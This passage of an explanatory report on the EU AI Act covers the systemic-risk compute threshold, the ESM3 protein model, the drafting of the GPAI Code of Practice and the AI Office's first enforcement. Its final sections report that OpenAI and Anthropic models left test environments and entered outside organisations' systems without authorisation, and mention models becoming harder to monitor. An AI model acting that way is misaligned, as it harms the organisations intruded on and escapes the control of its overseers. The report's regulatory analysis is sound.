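It can also be hard to tell whether a company has modified the model or only the system around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and found no clear and consistent boundary between the two. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus other components such as the user interface. Under that definition, if the insurer let the model search its claims database and make payments, it would be changing the system but not the model.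 Such a change could matter more than the fine-tuning. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider a model's tools, but the computing threshold does not reflect them.

### A filter or a theory of risk?

Because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones, it has what Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". Suppose a model is among the best in January and has ten million users. If competitors have released much better models by September, the January model no longer has high-impact capabilities under the definition, although the model and its users are the same. If progress stalls and twenty models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

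The presumption hides this problem at first, because the threshold stays at 10<sup>25</sup> when better models appear. The January model remains in the category unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, but the provider's case gets stronger each time a competitor releases a better model.

Hacker and colleagues also object that the Act attributes systemic risk to individual models, whereas finance researchers study how the parts of a system interact. If ten banks use ten ordinary models trained on similar data, the banks might all sell the same shares during a crisis and make it worse. None of the models would need advanced capabilities, and all ten could be far below the computing threshold.

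The paper proposes four criteria instead: the scale of the damage, whether it extends beyond the individual victims to society, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. Large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage all qualify as systemic risks under these criteria. The criteria describe systemic risk better than the Act does, but they would not help the AI Office decide which companies to supervise, because almost any serious flaw in a popular model could meet them.

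A computing threshold is useful for choosing which models to examine closely, even if it does not explain why a model is dangerous. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, but nobody can test the model yet. The Commission can compare the developer's figure with records of chip use and electricity. A small firm is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, because that would mean spending millions on training. The expensive work of finding out what a model can do and how it might cause harm comes later, and only for models above the threshold.

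Hacker and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that thresholds can give firms certainty, spare smaller companies and direct enforcement to the most likely sources of risk, but they object to making this practical choice part of the definition of systemic risk. They propose that the Act define systemic risk broadly and state separately which providers have duties, for example by computation, benchmark results, release date or company size. That would be a clear improvement, because the Commission could then change the threshold without implying that the models below it had become safe.

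The Digital Services Act already works roughly like this, which is one reason they prefer it. A platform keeps its duties as long as it has enough users, however old its technology is. But other scholars they cite complain that the open list of risks lets political pressure and negotiation with platforms determine what systemic risk means.

The number of users is also a better guide to some risks than to others. It indicates how many people a biased or unreliable model could affect, but a model with only five users can still be dangerous if one of them uses it to build a weapon. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, examines reach for the Commission. It is one of six external studies, which also cover computing thresholds and modified models, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific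 reports* (2025).

When a company builds a model into a very large platform, both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act can apply. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the company's risk management under the Digital Services Act is presumed to fulfil the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the company examines the model and the platform together. For example, a false answer that one chatbot user would have seen can reach millions if a search engine puts it at the top of the page.

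### A protein model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. There are versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download the smallest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the systemic-risk duties should apply to ESM3 because it could help someone develop a biological weapon.

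They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these estimates on the model's documentation and did not test them in experiments. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Peppin and colleagues consider current biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

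If ESM3 could help someone create a new pathogen, that looks like the kind of risk the legislators had in mind. Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development, and such a pathogen could harm public health across the Union. However, Article 3(65) covers only risks from general-purpose models, so ESM3 must first qualify as one.

Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structure and describe their function. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting missing parts of the data. But all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and Recital 99's examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video.

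In its guidelines, the Commission looks for more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. It argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the rules include those trained only to play chess or to model the weather.

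Qureshi and colleagues put the training of the smallest version of ESM3 at 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so they believe it fails only the language part of this test. That figure is too high for a model of its size. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, about one-fifteenth of the threshold. Their figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. The smallest version, which anyone can download, therefore seems to fail the computation part as well.

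Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, and Qureshi and colleagues see this as a sign that the legislators were thinking of biological risks. They may well be right, but the words could also refer to a general model that can read such sequences, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A protein model far more dangerous than such a general model could therefore remain outside the systemic-risk rules, even if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

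Qureshi and colleagues consider several remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one field. The legislators could amend Article 51 so that the criteria in Annex XIII apply to any model. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls. They favour designating ESM3 and revising the guidelines, because this would be quick.

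An amendment would take longer but cause fewer side effects. If enough different protein tasks made a model general-purpose, the same argument would apply to models for chemistry or the weather, and the providers of many harmless scientific tools might have to write documentation and a copyright policy. No remedy would do much about the smallest version of ESM3, because the usual safeguard is restricting access, and people already have copies.

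### An unchanged threshold

The threshold is still 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, which includes the Digital Omnibus changes, has the same figure as the 2024 law.

The Commission has long treated the computing threshold as provisional. Its question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describes the threshold as a way to single out the most advanced models and says that the value could change or further thresholds could follow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) says that experts and EU governments had urged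 an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

It is unclear how many models now exceed the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by May. The same website gave a figure of 12 in April, so its numbers are a weak basis for judging how fast the total is growing. Such counts also rely partly on outside estimates and may include models not offered in the EU. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

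The Commission could raise the threshold to, say, 10<sup>26</sup> through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The presumption would then no longer apply to the 405-billion-parameter model. Its provider would no longer have to assess systemic risks, unless the model still had high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated it. The AI Office could concentrate on newer models, but the older one would pose the same risks as before.

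If the threshold stays where it is, more providers of fairly ordinary models will have to notify the Commission and either argue for an exception or meet the extra duties. That takes time and money, but providers at least have a procedure for objecting. People who might be harmed by a model below a higher threshold have no equivalent way to bring it into the category, so a threshold that is somewhat too low is better than one that is too high.

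## The Code of Practice and its list of systemic risks

Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has four duties. It must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests, in which people try to make the model do something harmful. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware.

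CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about how providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 does not specify which risks to look for, how to test for them, or when a model is too dangerous to release. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives detailed guidance on risks such as cyberattacks, but much vaguer guidance on discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights.

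### Why the Act relies on a code

Elsewhere the Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) expected the standards bodies to need up to three years, but the duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice, which providers can rely on until a standard is ready. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies in another adequate way.

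Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. Following the Code does not, although CSET and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) both describe its benefit that way. The Code's first objective includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signatories still benefit in practice because, according to the European Commission, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable and reduces their paperwork.

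The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The process began in July 2024, involved more than 1,400 people and drew over 1,600 written submissions. AI companies also had their own workshops with the drafters, and Torchio and Goodger cite a Corporate Europe Observatory report that describes this as privileged access. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July.

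### How discrimination left the main list

The drafters had to decide which risks every signatory must assess. Their list changed with each version.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Position of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
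| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the main list, if illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | On an optional list |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | The same four | An example that signatories must draw on when they search for further risks |

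The six risks in the first row come from DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a law firm's summary.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how its drafters chose the risks. Besides the Act's definition, they considered whether a risk was fast-moving or hard to reverse, whether major international reports recognised it, and whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess it. They evidently thought discrimination met these criteria, and gave as examples models used in automated decisions about large numbers of people and models that pass on illegal patterns to many products. They put privacy, surveillance and sexual images made without consent on a second list, which signatories had to consider only when looking for additional risks.

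Being on the main list mattered because the second draft required signatories to define risk tiers for every risk they identified, including at least one tier they considered unacceptable. A company would therefore have had to write down in advance what level of discrimination it considered unacceptable.

The third draft removed that obligation. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the drafters' summary of the change, which made tiers mandatory for the selected risks and optional for all others. The optional list now included risks to non-discrimination, privacy and free expression, as well as major accidents. Torchio and Goodger say discrimination was downgraded in the second draft, but that draft still listed it as one of the five main risks.

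The drafters did not dispute that these risks were serious. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), they thought the risks were "better addressed" through the Act's rules on AI systems and through other laws, including data protection law and the Digital Services Act. They also required a systemic risk to be linked to the special capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider had to consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but had to assess it further only if it was specific to those capabilities.

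### The protests of March 2025

Eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in a letter published on 25 March. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Council. They objected that the negotiators had never intended to make the assessment of rights risks voluntary. In their view, the Code's drafters had confused the test for whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category with the list of risks its provider must assess. The Digital Services Act treats the two separately.

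Several organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and 5Rights, supported them in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They warned that an optional list would also weaken the Code's other safeguards, because outside experts would check only the risks that the provider had chosen, and the provider could withhold information about the rest from companies that build on its model.

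The negotiators know what they meant to agree, but a court would start from the text, which partly supports each side. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. But the definition also requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that phrase would have little effect if the negotiators' reading were right. The better conclusion is that a provider has to find out whether its model's effect on discrimination meets the definition, which an optional list did not clearly require.

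CDT also examined whether other laws would fill the gap. A chatbot that gives jobseekers career advice may use one of the most advanced models and still not be classed as high-risk. In that case, neither the risk-management duty nor the fundamental rights impact assessment applies, even if the chatbot steers women towards lower-paid work. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" companies, does not require a rights assessment.

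The provider of a high-risk hiring tool can reduce discrimination that comes from the underlying model by testing the results, correcting the scores or switching to another model. CDT therefore goes too far when it argues that, even for such a tool, Article 9 would miss this discrimination because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. Still, the provider cannot retrain the model, and under the third draft it would have learned little about the training data. The final transparency chapter, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), helps somewhat. Companies that build on a model can ask for further information they need to understand its limits and comply with the Act, and signatories normally have 14 days to supply it.

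### The case for a short list

The drafters had better reasons for a short list than the protest letters suggest. One was that the rules target dangers specific to the most advanced models. In a statement on the final text, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers. They wanted the Commission to state that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. A small model from 2023 can mark down women's CVs, but it probably cannot plan and carry out a complex cyberattack. If the Code required only the largest developers to test for discrimination, employers could still use a smaller, equally biased model.

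But some forms of discrimination may grow with capability. CDT cites research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even while understanding the dialect better. A widely used model also spreads the same prejudice through many products at once. The argument for concentrating on the frontier is therefore a good reason to ask whether a newer model discriminates more than an older one.

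Measurability is a weaker argument for leaving discrimination off the main list. A developer can count how many simulated computer systems a model breaks into, but the lawfulness of a difference between men and women depends partly on the job and the employer's reasons. However, harmful manipulation is at least as hard to measure, and it stayed on the list. A laboratory test may show that a model changes people's opinions on a policy for a week, but not whether a campaign using the model would change an election result. Social scientists have tested for discrimination for decades by sending employers pairs of nearly identical applications.

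The third argument was about the burden of more assessments. Tech Policy Press reports that one participant in a closed discussion spoke of a need to reduce the burden on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI. The final Code gives about a dozen examples of risks beyond the four on the main list. A provider that fully assessed all of them would do about sixteen assessments instead of four, and might do each less thoroughly. The AI Office would also have to read the results. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

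The list could have been just as short with different risks, though, such as discrimination in place of loss of control. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments from the company that runs the best-known platform for sharing AI models, criticises the selected risks and argues that companies should concentrate on more immediate concerns.

### The final Safety and Security chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, ended the dispute with a compromise. It kept the four main risks, now called "specified" systemic risks, and replaced the optional list with a compulsory search for others.

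Every signatory must assess these four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including against critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

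Rights appear in this list only under manipulation, because manipulation could undermine democratic processes and exploit people's protected characteristics.

For the wider search, Measure 2.1 requires the signatory to use Appendix 1 to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatory must draw on the appendix's examples, which include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and free expression, as well as sexual images made without consent. It then examines each risk's nature and its sources, which may include "discriminatory bias" or a capability that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

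A risk from this search needs a full assessment only if it has three essential characteristics, the conditions in Article 3(65) on capabilities, market impact and spread. A specified risk goes straight to the next stage, but a company can drop discrimination from its assessment if it concludes that one of the three characteristics is missing. The final version therefore still distinguishes between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it for no longer doing so.

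This is still a clear improvement on the third draft, because the company must describe its search for risks in a report to the AI Office. If the company leaves discrimination out as a risk, the AI Office can ask why.

For every risk that remains, the company takes the following steps:

1. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and gathers evidence, for example from research, past incidents or interviews with people whom the model may affect.
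2. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The testers need enough access, computing power and time, and the Code considers 20 working days appropriate for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to or safer than a model already found safe, or the company has searched in good time and found nobody suitable.
3. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. A verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.
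4. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it set earlier, and allows a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, it must not go ahead. It can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and must then repeat the assessment.

The company records all this in two documents. Its Safety and Security Framework sets out its general procedure and acceptance criteria, and the company must finalise it at least two weeks before releasing the model. A Model Report explains why that model's risks are acceptable, and includes the test results and at least five random examples from each relevant test. The company normally sends this report to the AI Office by the day of release, though the Office may allow up to 15 more working days if the company is acting in good faith. The company generally updates the report every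 six months for its most capable models.

Torchio and Goodger call this timing dangerous because the regulator may learn about a new capability only when the public can already use it. The Framework partly addresses this problem, because it must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier. But a forecast is a poor substitute for test results, and a company that has announced a release date will be reluctant to change it.

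The acceptance criteria are the core of the chapter, and the company writes them itself. CSET considers it critical that the company sets them in advance, so that it cannot quietly raise its tolerance for risk just before a release. But as under Article 9, a company that chooses a lax threshold at the start can still comply fully with the procedure.

For the specified risks, the company must use measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For any other risk, Measure 4.1 allows "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code does not specify these criteria.

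### Two risks in the same procedure

Suppose a company is about to release a new language model and assesses two risks, cyber offence and large-scale discrimination in hiring.

| Step | Cyber offence | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Compulsory | The company decides whether the risk has the three essential characteristics |
| Scenario | A criminal with little training uses the model to break into hospital networks | Hundreds of hiring tools use the model and mark women down |
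| Test | The model tries to break into 40 simulated networks | The model shortlists from 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a man's or a woman's name |
| Older model | Breaks into 4 networks | Shortlists 30% of the men and 27% of the women |
| New model | Breaks into 18 networks | Shortlists 30% of the men and 25% of the women |
| Acceptance criterion | Unacceptable at 20 networks; safeguards needed from 16 | No agreed limit |

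For cyber offence, the company knows what to do. The new model is still below the unacceptable tier, but it falls within the safety margin, which starts at 16 networks. The company therefore trains the model to refuse suspicious requests and gives only vetted users access to its strongest hacking functions. It then hires outside testers to try to get around these safeguards, and they break into only two networks. The company reports both results and releases the model.

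These numbers are less reliable than they look, because simulated networks may be easier to attack than a real hospital's, and another company could set the unacceptable tier at 35 networks. CSET cites 2025 reports that found that fewer than half of the firms reviewed did substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism, and that almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk. But experts at least agree on what the test counts, because it is clear whether the model got into a network.

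The discrimination test is also easy to run. It takes 20,000 short answers, which would cost $300 at 1,500 tokens each and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. If hiring tools built on the model screened a million applications from women in a year, the gap of five percentage points would mean 50,000 fewer shortlist places for women.

The difficulties start with identification. The gap grew from three points to five, which suggests that the risk increases with capability. If Article 3(65) is read as comparing levels of risk, the company should probably keep discrimination on its list. A less careful company could point out that the older model was also biased, conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced models, and analyse it no further.

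The estimate of 50,000 also depends on how the hiring tools are designed, which the company does not control. If their makers ask the model for a score out of 100 instead of a yes or no, the gap might shrink to one point, or it might grow. Some tools hide applicants' names, which could also change the gap. The company could test the most common designs, but it may not know what they are. Experts assessing a cyberattack are similarly uncertain about the attacker, but they can assume a capable one and prepare for the worst, whereas a hiring tool has no equally obvious worst case.

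The best-known of the other tests for language models is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. It describes two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi, and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. If the text does not contain the answer, an unbiased model replies that it cannot tell. A model could do this nearly every time and still rate women's CVs lower than men's, because ranking real applications is a different task.

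The company then has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. It could require the gap to be no larger than the older model's three points, and the new model would fail. Or it could borrow the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that treats hiring as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The women's rate is 83% of the men's (25 divided by 30), so the same model would pass. As in Amsterdam, the result depends on the measure chosen, and neither EU law nor the Code sets a fixed percentage.

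Parts of the procedure also fit discrimination badly because the drafters designed them for dangerous capabilities. Risk tiers have to describe capabilities, whereas the Code calls bias a "propensity", a tendency to behave in a certain way. To count as "similarly safe" to an older model, a new one must not score higher on the relevant benchmarks. That makes sense for a hacking test, where a lower score means less danger, but it is backwards for accuracy on BBQ, where a lower score means more bias.

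A company should still do the assessment, because a gap of five points is worth knowing about even if nobody agrees on the limit. The company could try to reduce the gap through further training or warn the makers of hiring tools. The AI Office could make the results more comparable by publishing a standard set of CV pairs and requiring companies to report the gap for each. It would not have to decide which gap is lawful. Companies might tune their models to the test, but the AI Office could respond by changing the CVs regularly.

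### Who has signed, and what they publish

Most leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with Article 55. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour the authorities will want from companies that choose their own methods.

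Outsiders can see little of how signatories deal with rights. A signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. It need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe. Limiting publication protects details that could help an attacker, but that reason hardly applies to a test of how a model handles CVs. CSET considers the limited disclosure a significant loss for public scrutiny.

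The safety frameworks that companies published before the Code was final contained little on rights. The drafters had cited frameworks from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to support the third draft. According to the civil society letter, only one of them set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way. Google's and Meta's did not cover bias and discrimination.

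These frameworks show what companies chose to do when no law required them to consider rights, so they are not evidence that anyone has broken the Code. But they weaken one argument for the short list, because if the Code mainly follows what companies already do, it will reproduce the gaps in their practice.

Companies' reports on individual models contain somewhat more information. OpenAI and Anthropic published BBQ results for several of their 2025 models. But readers can't learn from these scores how many people a model could affect through hiring tools, or what result would have led the company to delay the release.

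### Interpretation still to come

The Code itself also needs interpretation. On 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report covers just one of the Code's ten safety commitments, Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Its research question is "How should Commitment 8 be interpreted?", and it concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

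Measure 8.1 is one of the more specific parts of the Code. It divides responsibility into four tasks: overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. It also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient, in which the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. A company whose head of research monitored the safety of that department's models could not rely on the presumption.

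A company may still wonder whether another arrangement would be acceptable, or how much independence is feasible for a small firm. The report usefully interprets the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist, which a company can act on more easily than a principle.

But companies already have some experience with risk committees and internal auditors, and much less with deciding whether a language model's bias is a systemic risk. Appendix 1 gives them only a list of examples and three abstract characteristics, so a similar report with worked cases on discrimination and privacy would help them more. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so the next review is due by the summer of 2027. Torchio and Goodger want the Office to add discrimination to the list of systemic risks.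 That would end the argument over whether to identify it as one, but companies would then need measurable tiers for discrimination, and somebody would first have to develop them.

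## The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not compel anyone to cooperate. It relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discussed risk assessments with the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during testing. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and these incidents became the first test of the rules.

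### Requests, evaluations, measures and fines

The mildest power is the request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to draw up, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must include a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for the answers.

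If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or have independent experts do so, as the European Commission's *Article 92* page explains. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials ask for the model's parameters, the servers that host it and all the access that the company's own employees have. Officials may also make the company switch off logging that would track their work.

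The Commission can then request corrective measures, including the withdrawal or recall of a model. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets it request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, on matters such as documentation and copyright, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model first and find a "serious and substantiated concern".

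The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

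Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, where there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The Code's chairs thought it would cover 5 to 15 providers, which would mean roughly three to eight safety staff per provider. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office.

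### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered without risking a fine, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Act makes no such exception.

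According to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. Its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

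Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the news outlet Euractiv, describes two sets of requests. The copyright requests went to the larger group, and the security requests went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the security requests did not cover every such developer because officials had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

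The security questions show how officials turn a broad duty into something they can check. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which any company could claim to have. The first two columns of this table match duties in the article with the reported questions, and the third gives invented examples of documents a company could use to answer them.

| Duty in Article 55 | What the AI Office asked about | A document that could answer |
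|---|---|---|
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Protection of the model and its physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or other AI systems | A report by testers whom the company hired to try to steal the model |
| Evaluate the model | Outside evaluators' access, and what the company did about their safety recommendations | A dated list of recommendations and responses |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Monitoring of how people use the model after release | The monitoring procedure and monthly figures on misuse |

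With such a list, an official can see that a company received twelve recommendations and acted on seven. It is harder to judge whether the other five mattered, and the list does not define how much protection is "adequate". But the official can ask about those five, and the company has to give reasons that someone can later compare with what happened.

The requests may also change what records companies keep. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, advises providers to check that their documents are complete and consistent, and to decide in advance who will answer the AI Office. This preparation is useful, but the safeguards described in consistent documents can still be poor.

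### Two intrusions during tests

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. However, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

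Both accounts could be true, because a private briefing for the Commission might not have reached Parliament. Article 55 does not require anyone to tell Parliament or the public. The official did not say how long before publication the companies had come forward, so outsiders cannot tell whether they reported promptly.

The AI Office later judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report. By 9 October the Commission had demanded more information from both, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises what it asked:

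- how many incidents had happened
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The first question suggests that, more than two months after the disclosures, the Commission still did not think it had the full picture.

Virkkunen also urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). This advice is sensible but would not have prevented these intrusions, which happened during the tests.

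### Were they "serious incidents"?

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". As adopted in 2024, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
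- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The first two results seem unlikely. The public accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and a platform for sharing AI models is hardly critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. Serious harm to property is possible if the repairs were expensive, but it is unclear whether the definition treats data as property.

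The result concerning fundamental rights may fit the break-in best. If a model gained access to the personal data of people in the EU, someone may have breached data protection law, which protects a Charter right. The definition does not require such a breach to be serious. In October, the Commission was still requesting the facts needed to determine whether a breach occurred.

The Code of Practice is clearer, because its signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for breaches of fundamental rights duties and other harms. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, so they would have struggled to argue that they did not have to report a model's unauthorised entry into another organisation's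 systems.

A voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition, so a company could argue that breaking a promise made in the Code did not break the law. That defence would be risky, because the Commission uses the Code to assess whether signatories comply.

The deadline also depends on how closely a company watches its own tests. Suppose engineers notice unusual network traffic on 1 June but trace it to their model only on 20 June. Under the Code they have until 25 June to report it. A company that rarely reads its test records would find out later and could report later. The Act's phrase "without undue delay" might rule out the later report if a court decided that a careful company would have looked sooner.

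### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

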